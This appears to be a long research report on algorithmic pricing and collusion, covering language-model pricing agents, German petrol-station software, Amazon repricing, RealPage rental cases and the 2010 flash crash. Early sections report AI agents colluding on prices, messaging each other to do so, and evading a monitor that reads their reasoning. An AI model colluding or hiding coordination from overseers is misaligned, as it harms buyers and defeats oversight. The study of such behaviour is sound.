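The model never learned to start the price war that would have stopped the cheater, although doing so would have earned it more than matching. Such a war requires a price that appears nowhere in the prompt, and the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. When Tran and Yu forced the model to try the price war in one response out of ten, it learned to use this strategy, but in three of four training runs its copies did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced it to. Tabular Q-learning, which tries every price, found the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times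 as much experience. The language models in these training runs are tiny compared with commercial ones, although Tran and Yu found that untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters hardly ever tried the price war either.

A firm that trains its model only against copies of that model may end up with competitive prices, while training against realistic rivals, some of whom undercut, may unintentionally teach the model to punish price cuts.

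### When agents can send messages

All the sellers described so far could see their rivals' prices or their own results but could not exchange messages, whereas real agents often have email or other channels. Fish and colleagues report that a 2026 Andon Labs blog post about Claude Opus 4.6 and Vending-Bench, the company's vending-machine simulation, described agents that used other means of communication to collude. They take this as a sign that collusion in real markets could be more severe than in their experiment.

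Sellers that message each other about prices are closer to an ordinary cartel than to tacit collusion, because the messages can serve as the evidence of an agreement that courts look for. A business simulation in which many things happen at once is also weaker evidence about causes than the experiments by Fish and colleagues, who could change one sentence in the instructions and attribute the difference in prices to it.

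Agents that can communicate do not necessarily enforce cooperation. Tran and Yu let agents in a simulated trading market send one message per round. The Qwen3-8B agents proposed acting together in 79–84% of their messages, but none made a threat or responded when the other agent stopped cooperating.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. The sales prompt led to lower prices than the profit prompt, but they were still well above the competitive level. Directly prohibiting collusion has worked no better. *Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, uses a simulated market in which two firms each decide how much of two products to make. In earlier work by Lin and colleagues, language-model agents in this setting divided the market without communicating, each giving up the product that the other could make more cheaply.

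In Lee's summary, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three conditions, with agents built on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first condition had no rules, the second forbade collusion in the prompt, and the third used a mechanism outside the agents to enforce public rules. The prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same one. These results fit the earlier argument that a remedy has to come from outside the pair of sellers. A real enforcer would need enough information about the sellers to recognise collusion, which is much easier in a simulation with known costs.

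Monitoring what agents write may not reliably reveal collusion. Tran and Yu cite work by Dohun Lee and Hyunwoo Park (2026) showing that collusion among language-model pricing agents can escape a monitor that reads their reasoning. In Tran and Yu's own results, most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so what agents write can also suggest behavior that doesn't occur. Forcing price cuts in a copy of the market gives better evidence, but it requires access to the agent, and the copy must be realistic.

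Changing how sellers connect the model to the market has more support. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that assigned probabilities to prices based on summarised results priced competitively against copies of themselves, but they could still take part in high-price patterns with rivals that were set up differently. This arrangement also helps regulators, because the audit proposed by Hartline and colleagues requires the probability that a program would choose each price, and these agents record those probabilities.

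## Evidence from pricing software in real markets

Pricing software is harder to study in real markets than in simulations, where researchers know the sellers' costs, choose the programs and can run the same market again without them. Economists who study real sellers often have little more than the prices. They have to work out which sellers use software, what those sellers would have charged without it, and whether any increase came from weaker competition or just from better predictions of demand. The best-known attempt concerns petrol stations in Germany, where the law makes every price public.

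### Finding the petrol stations that used software

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office within a minute. Websites, phone apps and car navigation systems then show the prices to drivers. The authorities introduced the rule because they were worried about tacit collusion, so prices may have been above the competitive level before learning software arrived.

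Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Their paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, was a draft of a study that the *Journal of Political Economy* later published. They calculated each station's margin, which is the pump price without value added tax minus the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage area.

Fuel companies and software vendors keep secret which stations have bought pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from how each station behaved. Software can change prices more often than a manager can and respond to rivals faster, so the 2021 draft tracked the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the time a station took to respond to a rival's change. For each measure, a statistical test compared the station's behaviour before and after every possible week and picked the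 week with the sharpest change, known as a structural break.

Because a break in one measure could have many causes, such as a new manager, the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures broke within four weeks of each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes the version of the study that the journal accepted. That version kept the number of price changes and the speed of response as measures, and added how strongly a station reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. It classified about 20% of stations as adopters, compared with about 30% in the 2021 draft.

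Most of the breaks fell in the middle of 2017, when trade publications and vendors' advertising suggest the software became widely available in Germany. That timing is the main reason to think the breaks reflect adoption of the software. But a station that installed pricing software before 2016 would show no break and would count as a non-adopter. If such stations earned higher margins, the estimated effect of the software would be too small.

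### Why headquarters matter

Comparing adopters directly with other stations would be misleading. A station might install software because a skilled manager has taken over or local conditions have changed, and either could raise its margin by itself. Economists try to solve this problem with an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption.

Assad and colleagues used the decisions of brand headquarters. Most German stations belong to a brand such as Aral or Shell, whose headquarters can train staff, provide technical support and help pay for new equipment, which can cost a station thousands of euros. A station is more likely to adopt the software when its brand backs it, but a decision made for a whole brand should not depend on what is happening at one station. Headquarters do not announce these decisions, so the researchers inferred them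 from the share of a brand's stations that had already shown the breaks in pricing behavior.

The instrument would fail if headquarters made other changes that affected prices at the same time. For example, if a brand introduced software in 2017 as part of a nationwide plan to raise prices, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the whole plan. As a check, the researchers used a different instrument, the availability and quality of local broadband, which cloud-based software needs. The estimated effects were similar but somewhat larger. The researchers also repeated the analysis without Shell stations and their direct competitors, because Shell had promised in 2015 to match the lowest nearby price for holders of its loyalty card. The main findings did not change.

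### The test with two stations

Software can raise margins without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand better. That would also benefit petrol stations with no competitor in their postcode. But Assad and colleagues found no significant change in the average margins of such stations after they adopted the software, and their highest prices fell. Adopters with competitors earned 0.9 cents more per litre.

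In the 2021 draft, margins in markets with exactly two stations did not change when only one station adopted the software. If the software simply made each station better at pricing, a single adopter should have gained. Where both stations adopted, the average margin was 3.2 cents per litre higher than where neither had, an increase of about 38%. Prices rose by about 4 cents per litre, or two euros for a 50-litre tank.

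This pattern fits tacit collusion, which needs both sellers to respond to each other. It fits less well with Brown and MacKay's simplest case, in which one faster firm is enough to raise prices. Clark and Ershov add that increases of this size are in line with earlier estimates of how much coordination raises petrol margins, including research on a price-fixing cartel.

The estimates changed as the study developed. A 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported gains of 9% and 28%. The abstract of the published article by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describes the pattern without percentages, so Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted version is the closest guide to the final figures. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announces a talk that Ershov gave after publication, gives an even lower figure.

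| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% (only in markets with competitors) | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 draft | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| 2024 talk | not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

In every version of the study, margins rise only for stations with competitors, and in small markets only if all the stations adopt the pricing software. The size of the increase is less certain, so a range of 30–40% is safer than a single figure. Some variation in the estimates is expected because the definition of an adopter changes between versions.

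### What the petrol records leave open

In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also look for signs that the programs learned to avoid competing. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Once both had it, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. They conclude that the programs learned that undercutting would be unprofitable.

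A seller that considers only its current profit would normally follow price increases as well as cuts, so following only cuts looks more like punishment than the language-model sellers' tendency to follow a rival's last price. But a programmer could also have written a rule that matches every cut, in which case the software would not have learned this behaviour, although drivers would still pay more. Owners may also have taken a year to trust the programs with larger price changes.

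Nobody outside the industry knows which software the stations used. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to German stations since the summer. Harrington (2024) writes that a2i's software was widely adopted in Germany, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. Another vendor, Kalibrate, had contracts with two brands there.

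If neighbouring stations bought the same program, the vendor may have linked their prices. If they bought separately developed programs, those programs arrived at high prices on their own, which would be much closer to the Q-learning simulations. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software to find out which programs stations use.

It is equally unclear how the programs learn. The most detailed public description is an article about a2i's program, which gathers data on prices, sales and traffic, uses a neural network to predict the results of different prices, and then sets prices to meet the owner's goal. The program takes rivals' prices into account but does not explicitly model how rivals behave, and the article does not mention any experimenting. According to theory that Assad and colleagues cite, a program cannot reach a collusive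 equilibrium if it only learns from rivals' past responses and picks the best price for the moment. A program that plans a sequence of prices might reach one, especially where it can see every rival's price within a minute.

It is hard to blame individual stations. Kalibrate states that 80–90% of owners do not customise the program or interfere with it. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any vendor or brand. However, some vendors advertised that their software helps to avoid price wars, which suggests they knew that softer competition was part of what they were selling.

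This makes the German stations the best real-world candidate for an AI-shifted equilibrium, and the study compares them with stations where people still set the prices. The evidence is weaker on how long the higher prices lasted. Most adopters changed their behaviour in mid-2017, margins in fully automated markets rose about a year later, and the data end in December 2018. For a typical market, the data would therefore cover only about half a year of higher margins.

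A later change in German law offers some evidence about remedies. Under a rule that took effect on 1 April 2026, fuel stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time (Rengier and Preetz, 2026, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*). Violations can bring fines of up to 100,000 euros. The legislature passed the rule in two weeks as part of a response to high fuel prices. Although the rule was not aimed at software in particular, it prevents programs from raising prices many times a day.

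DICE (2026), a study of about 15,000 stations by the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics and ZEW Mannheim, found that petrol margins rose by about six cents per litre after the rule took effect. That is nearly twice the increase that the 2021 draft attributed to software in two-station markets. The comparison covers only two weeks on either side of the change, when a war was disrupting fuel markets. Still, slowing programs down does not necessarily make sellers compete harder, and the rule could plausibly have raised margins. A station that cuts its price cannot raise it again until the next noon, which makes cutting riskier, and noon gives every station the same moment to raise prices.

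### Resetting prices on Amazon

Merchants' pricing programs on Amazon's marketplace are mostly simpler than the learning software in the simulations, and researchers can observe more of what they do. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, collected four months of prices for 1,641 best-selling products. They identified more than 500 merchants who were probably using automated pricing because their prices closely tracked another price, such as the lowest offer. Calvano and colleagues' figure of more than a third of sellers comes from this paper.

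Wilson, quoted in Website Magazine's *The Buy Box and Algorithmic Pricing in Focus*, said that 60% of the sellers using algorithms charged more than the lowest price for the product. They could still win sales through the Buy Box, where Amazon places one seller's offer behind the product page's main purchase button. Northeastern University, where the researchers worked, reported that Amazon was much more likely to feature sellers who used algorithmic pricing, even though their prices might be higher. A merchant's success with such software therefore depends partly on Amazon's system for choosing which offer to display.

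In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff finds that merchants cut their own prices by 16.93% on average when they began using repricing software, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. A common type of repricing rule charges slightly less than the lowest rival, so when several merchants use such a rule, the price soon falls to the lowest level they allow.

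Vendors responded by adding "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price, often at night, in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two merchants sell the same product, which costs each of them 10, and buyers will pay up to 20. Each merchant's program undercuts the other by one cent. Without a reset, the price falls to 10 and stays there. If one program jumps to 20 at midnight, the other follows to 19.99, because its rule depends only on the rival's price. If the price then drops by a cent each minute, it doesn't reach 10 again until late afternoon, and it averages about 13.50 over the day. The reset works because the rival's rule is predictable, even if the program that raises its price makes no threats and learns nothing about its rival.

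Musolff found that when one merchant adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. A fall of 9.67% followed by a rise of 11.4% would leave a price less than 1% above where it started. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of markets, but it suggests that resetting may so far have done little more than reverse the earlier price war's effect.

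The longer-term prediction is less favourable to buyers, because prices could rise significantly if more merchants adopted repricing programs and the available programs stayed the same. The price cycles look like the Edgeworth cycles of Klein's Q-learning programs, which were generally not an equilibrium, but Musolff's data fit better with a model in which merchants choose from a limited set of simple programs and then let them run. In this model, the choice of programs is an equilibrium, and the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Cycling was still relatively rare, even though the sample included only products for which at least one merchant used a repricing program.

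Vendors of pricing software for Amazon merchants openly advertise programs that "look to raise prices 24/7" once the client has won the Buy Box, according to an article in The Sling, which covers competition policy. The programmer who writes a reset and the merchant who switches it on both hope that rivals will charge more. However, the article finds no obvious sharing of sensitive information between merchants, and resetting involves no agreement, so the law on price-fixing does not cover it. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that regulators' focus on collusion is too narrow, because prices can rise without it, as they do in Brown and MacKay's model.

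### One vendor for many landlords

In rental housing, researchers do know which software many of the competitors used. Around 2005, large American apartment managers began using programs that recommend a rent for each vacant apartment. Two products, RealPage's YieldStar and Rainmaker's Lease Rent Options (LRO), dominated this market until 2017, when RealPage bought LRO.

According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, which cites investigative reporting, YieldStar's rent recommendations drew on public listings as well as occupancy rates, lease renewals, discounts and the rents that other participating landlords charged. Critics and litigants allege that hundreds of landlords in the same city received similar recommendations based on this shared data, which would coordinate their rents without any direct contact. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive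 Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that landlords used the two products for at least 10% of all rental units in the country, and that nearly one in four units in apartment buildings had its rent set with a RealPage algorithm.

Rental pricing software may raise rents because it helps landlords respond faster to the market, or because it recommends the rents that maximise its users' combined profits. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate these effects. They used press releases, industry surveys and social media profiles to identify which management companies had adopted the software, and when. They then matched this with annual rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

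A recession helps to distinguish the two explanations, because landlords who respond quickly to falling demand will cut rents, while landlords who coordinate will charge at least as much as others. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than comparable buildings without it and had fewer empty flats. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. The recession result is strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive to demand, and tenants benefited in those years. The recovery result fits both explanations.

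Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods where more or fewer buildings used the same rent-setting software. If the software only made rents more accurate, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings nearby adopt it. If it coordinated its users, rents should rise while occupancy falls. They found higher rents and lower occupancy where more nearby buildings used the same product, and no significant effect from nearby buildings that used the competing product. Costs that rose at the same time in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so the researchers did not treat it as conclusive.

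Their main test uses a model of how renters choose between flats, estimated for ten cities. The model predicts the markup a landlord would add to its costs to maximise its own profit, and the markup it would add to maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same software. Subtracting either markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. In an invented example, if a flat rents for $1,500 and the two markups are $300 and $325, the implied costs are $1,200 and $1,175. The researchers then tested which set of implied costs behaved like real costs by checking whether they moved with things that affect competition but shouldn't affect the cost of running a building.

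The test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar's users, and among LRO's users before the acquisition. It found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products. For the combined company after 2017, the comparison with full coordination was not statistically significant either, which fits RealPage's statement that it kept the systems separate.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised markups by an average of $25 per flat per month in 2019, and that landlords used the software for about 4.2 million flats. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although those two figures imply about $1.26 billion. The $25 is the difference between two modelled markups, so its accuracy depends on how well the model describes renters' choices. The researchers had no access to the algorithms, cannot explain how the coordination arose, and did not judge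 whether it was legal.

Economists still disagree about how to read these results. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing information can change rents even when every landlord maximises its own profit, so pooled data could raise rents without collusion. The estimate of $25 a month also seems small for such a large coordinated group. A 2026 PYMNTS article offers an explanation based on a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. Nearly full buildings have few flats for tenants who leave more expensive rivals, so they hardly compete for those tenants and have less to gain from coordinating.

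### When shared software counts as an agreement

The American requirement of an agreement comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act. Under the per se rule, courts treat a plain agreement between rivals to fix prices as illegal, whatever its effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to prove that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market.

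Competitors can reach an agreement through a shared vendor without speaking to one another. In this arrangement, called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, each competitor makes a deal with the same company, knowing that the others are doing so too. Tenants began suing RealPage and its clients on this theory in 2022, and in December 2023 a federal court in Tennessee allowed the consolidated case over apartment rents to go ahead.

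The court applied the rule of reason instead of treating the scheme as ordinary price-fixing. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons: the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, and did not fully delegate their rents to the program; nothing enforced the program's recommendations; and algorithmic pricing was new. A year later, in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a case about another vendor's rental software, a federal judge in Seattle held that the stricter per se rule applied to the tenants' allegations.

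In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests claimed that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had kept room prices high by using the same pricing software, which Rainmaker had originally developed. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the case in 2024. The guests then dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and appealed only their claim about the licence agreements between the vendor and each hotel. In August 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It found that the licences did not limit how the hotels competed and that each hotel remained free to ignore the software's price recommendations.

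*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* concerned Atlantic City casino hotels and the same family of software. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024. The guests had not alleged that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels had adopted it at different times over many years. The main difference from the rental cases is the treatment of data. A program that learns from one hotel's own records and its rivals' public prices looks to a court like any other business tool, even if every competitor buys it, whereas using one landlord's private rents to make recommendations to another looks more like an exchange between competitors.

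The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, accusing it of "an unlawful scheme to decrease competition among landlords". They settled in November 2025, and RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Under the proposed court order, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend current rents. The company may train its models on such data only when it is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Lawsuits by state attorneys general, and against other vendors such as Yardi, were still under way in February 2026, according to Calder-Wang and Kim.

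RealPage is a weaker example of harm without a culprit than the German petrol stations, because one company designed the program, collected the data and chose how to use it. An order against that company can change the recommendations for millions of flats. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether a single agent could have considerably reduced the harm, and RealPage could have. The finding that users coordinated within each product but not between products also supports this conclusion. The landlords' responsibility depends on what they knew. A manager who expected the program to match rents to the season is less responsible than one who contributed private data because rivals did the same.

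McQuade (2025) argues in the *Iowa Law Review* that existing law does not adequately cover schemes like RealPage's, and that new laws should target their essential features without burdening harmless ones. Some legislators have also decided that existing law is not enough. In October 2025, New York passed a law that bans software from coordinating rents between landlords. It covers programs that collect rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyse them with an algorithm and recommend rents or lease terms. It applies both to suppliers of such software and to landlords who use it knowingly or recklessly.

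California's law, in force since January 2026, is broader because it covers every industry. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and it forbids pressuring others to adopt a price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, since a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms.

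Neither law would do much about two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned on their own to keep prices high, because the stations share no vendor or private data and have made no agreement. Clark and Ershov note that adopting pricing software unilaterally is lawful in most jurisdictions. They suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that respond to a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high. Like the audit that Hartline and colleagues propose, these tests would not depend on finding an agreement.

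In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, considered two legal changes in case evidence emerged that algorithms were making markets more collusive. Firms accused of anticompetitive conduct could have to prove that their software had not contributed to it, and European law could extend liability to the outside companies that supply the software. The petrol study found such evidence in Germany, but it did not identify the programs or their vendors, so an authority would have to identify the supplier before holding it liable.

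## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

It is still unclear whether the pricing programs at German petrol stations learned anything, but the programs behind the flash crash did not. They followed fixed rules that people had written. The crash is therefore evidence about how automated systems affect one another, and only indirect evidence about systems that adapt.

The CFTC and SEC staffs published their full reconstruction of the crash on 30 September 2010. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they had released preliminary findings on 18 May, and recommendations to regulators followed in February 2011. Economists have since disputed parts of the reconstruction, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a man it does not mention.

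### A market short of buyers

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Its holder gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves, so with the index near 1,100 one contract was worth about $55,000. Kirilenko and colleagues note that more money changes hands in the E-mini than in any other American share-index product. All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where no firm is required to keep offering to buy and sell.

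A trader can post an offer at a stated price and wait, or accept one already posted. The waiting offers make up the order book. A seller in a hurry accepts the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on down the book, so the price falls further when fewer buyers are waiting. A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a large amount quickly without moving the price much.

Liquidity had been shrinking for hours on 6 May as news about Greece's government debt unsettled investors. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that offers to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time. Offers to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, fell from about $275 million to $220 million. By then the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5%, and the VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect share prices to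 move, had risen 22.5% since the opening.

### Selling 9% of the volume

At 2:32 the fund company, which press reports soon identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started its program. The company owned shares and was selling futures to protect itself against a further fall. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

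The market absorbed the first contracts. Some went to investors who wanted to hold them, and others to arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis while selling SPY or the underlying shares. The arbitrageurs profited from small gaps between the prices and passed the selling pressure on to the share market. High-frequency traders also bought, building up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. As a group they seldom hold more than three or four thousand, so from 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000, accepting existing bids instead of waiting for a better price. During those four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the total volume, and the E-mini's price fell by about 3%.

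The price fell fastest between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. High-frequency traders bought and resold over 27,000 contracts in those seconds, 49% of the volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The CFTC and SEC staffs compared this to a game of hot potato. Offers to buy dwindled to about 1,050 contracts, worth $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds and reached its low for the day, 1056.

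### How volume fed the selling

The 9% rule is sensible on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means that there are many buyers and a large sale will be easy to hide among other trades. The rule fails when volume rises for some other reason. If programs pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new buyers who want to hold them, and a seller that follows volume then sells faster.

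An invented example shows how this can build up. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, whatever the program does. In its first minute, the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, total volume is 10,900, and the program sells 981 in the next minute. But if high-frequency traders pass the contracts on, so that each one trades six times within the minute, total volume is 10,000 + 6 × 900 = 15,400, and the program sells 1,386. In general, when each contract trades k times,

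next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + k × this minute's sales)

The table gives the number of contracts that the program sells each minute.

| Minute | Each contract trades once | Each trades 6 times | Each trades 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 8,959 |

The program's selling speeds up and then levels off in the first two columns, at 989 contracts a minute in the first and about 1,960 in the second. In the last column it keeps speeding up, because k is above 1/0.09, or about 11. Above that value, each contract sold adds enough volume to make the program sell more than one contract in the next minute, so the selling grows until the program has nothing left to sell or the passing slows down. The number of investors who want to hold the contracts is the same in every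 column.

The CFTC and SEC staffs described this loop but did not estimate how often each contract changed hands, so readers cannot tell from their report which column the real market resembled. The actual sale did speed up. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, an average of 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than 6,500 a minute.

But prices were rising quickly during that second, faster phase, so the program's selling cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers. The fund company was also not the only large seller. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the program accounted for fewer than half of these. Investors who were adding to their holdings bought about 50,000. After the report came out, CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that the sale was legitimate, in line with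 market practice, and about 1.3% of the E-mini contracts traded that day. CME had its own reputation to protect, but the figures are not in dispute. They suggest that the sale was large enough to matter in a market already short of buyers, but would probably have been harmless in a normal one.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is meant to prevent cascades in which a falling price triggers stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level), which push the price lower and trigger more of them. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it acted when such orders would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the pause traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each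 morning.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and soon began to climb. The pause had interrupted the hot potato trading and given slower buyers a moment to place orders. The timing supports the view that the pause ended the crash, but the price had already fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. One episode is not enough to separate the two explanations.

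### The spread to single shares

As the E-mini recovered, a second crisis began in individual shares and exchange-traded funds. Many of the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause trading when prices moved more than a set amount. The firms told CFTC and SEC staff that their systems had paused at around 2:45 p.m. and that people then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some suspected that their price data were wrong. Others worried that the exchanges would later cancel some of their trades and leave them with only half of a matched purchase and sale. Several feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

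Some firms resumed trading at less generous prices, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Firms that normally fill retail customers' orders from their own holdings instead sent most of those orders to the public exchanges, where the orders competed for the few buyers left. Stop-loss orders from ordinary investors made matters worse.

Market orders accept the best price available. Where real offers had run out, that price was a "stub quote". Market makers, firms that undertake to quote prices at all times, had posted stub quotes to nominally meet that duty, at prices so far from the market that they expected no one to accept them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. But over 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

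By about 3:00 p.m. most shares were back at sensible prices. The exchanges cancelled only trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold shares at half that price was left with the loss.

The crisis in shares is a clearer case of structural harm than the fall in futures. Each firm paused as a precaution, and a firm that paused alone would have protected itself with little harm to anyone. When many paused together, they removed the buyers that everybody, including the cautious firms, was counting on. The exchange's pause in the E-mini did not have this effect because it stopped all traders at once, so nobody had to trade in a market that the others had left.

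### Who bought and who sold

Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of the more than 15,000 accounts. They sorted the accounts by behaviour because traders in the E-mini have no official roles. An early version of their work informed the official report.

They counted an account as an intermediary if it traded actively on the three days before the crash and kept its net holding small relative to its trading, both minute by minute and at the end of the day. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders. They called the rest, around 190 on a typical day, market makers, although none of them had an obligation to trade. Accounts whose net purchases or sales over a day were at least 15% of their trading volume were fundamental buyers or sellers. Small accounts were a separate group, and the remaining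 accounts, including those of arbitrageurs, were opportunistic traders. Intermediaries kept their label on 6 May however they traded that day, so the method did not assume that they behaved as usual.

High-frequency traders' share of trading fell from 34% on the earlier days to 29% on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded far more contracts than usual. Their net position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. Both were very small compared with the sale of 75,000 contracts. Opportunistic traders absorbed most of the gap between fundamental sellers and buyers, probably because arbitrageurs among them could limit their overall risk by selling shares at the same time.

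Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices changed. On ordinary days market makers bought when the price fell and sold when it rose, as textbook dealers do. High-frequency traders did the opposite over very short periods. When they were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. They took a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at a given price just before the price moved up, and posted many of the first new offers at the higher price. This fits a theory called stale quote sniping, in which the fastest traders react to news by accepting offers before slower traders can withdraw them.

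During the crash, statistical tests detected a change in the market makers' trading pattern but not in that of the high-frequency traders. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell sharply. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

Successive versions of the study describe the high-frequency traders' responsibility differently. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but worsened it by how they responded to the selling. The 2014 version said that they did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The abstract of the published article makes neither claim and reports only that their trading pattern stayed the same. The more cautious wording is reasonable because the comparison shows only which movements occurred together, and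 prices and holdings influence each other.

The unchanged pattern means that these traders neither panicked nor adopted a new, predatory strategy. It also means that they kept selling quickly whenever their holdings grew, which does little harm when other buyers are waiting but adds to the fall when there are none. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite the finding as evidence that automated systems can each behave as designed while their combined effect is destabilising. The finding supports that reading only for these 16 accounts. The firms that withdrew from the share market also behaved as designed, but they changed what they were doing.

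Aldridge and Krawciw also contrast older trading programs, whose fixed rules a firm can check, with agents that keep retraining while in use. The contrast is fair, but the 6 May crash shows that checking one program may reveal little. Anyone at the fund company could have read and understood the 9% rule, but the danger came from how other firms' programs would respond to the volume, which the code did not include.

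### Broken links between markets

The official account depends on arbitrageurs, who moved the selling from futures to shares. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied what happens when arbitrage stops. If the E-mini falls below the value of the shares in the index, arbitrageurs normally buy E-minis and sell shares until the gap closes, so a large seller of futures is in effect selling to investors in both markets. Without arbitrage, the seller can reach only the buyers already in the futures market, and the price has to fall much further to attract them.

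According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. This would help to explain why a sale that the wider market could have absorbed had such a large effect. The account-level data are partial evidence against this, because opportunistic traders, probably arbitrageurs, took on most of the surplus contracts in the minutes before the crash and were still buying during it. Both findings could be right if arbitrage worked at 2:40 but failed for a minute or so during the crash. On this view too, the cause is a gap between many traders' separate decisions, but the remedy would be to keep markets better connected rather than to slow down sellers.

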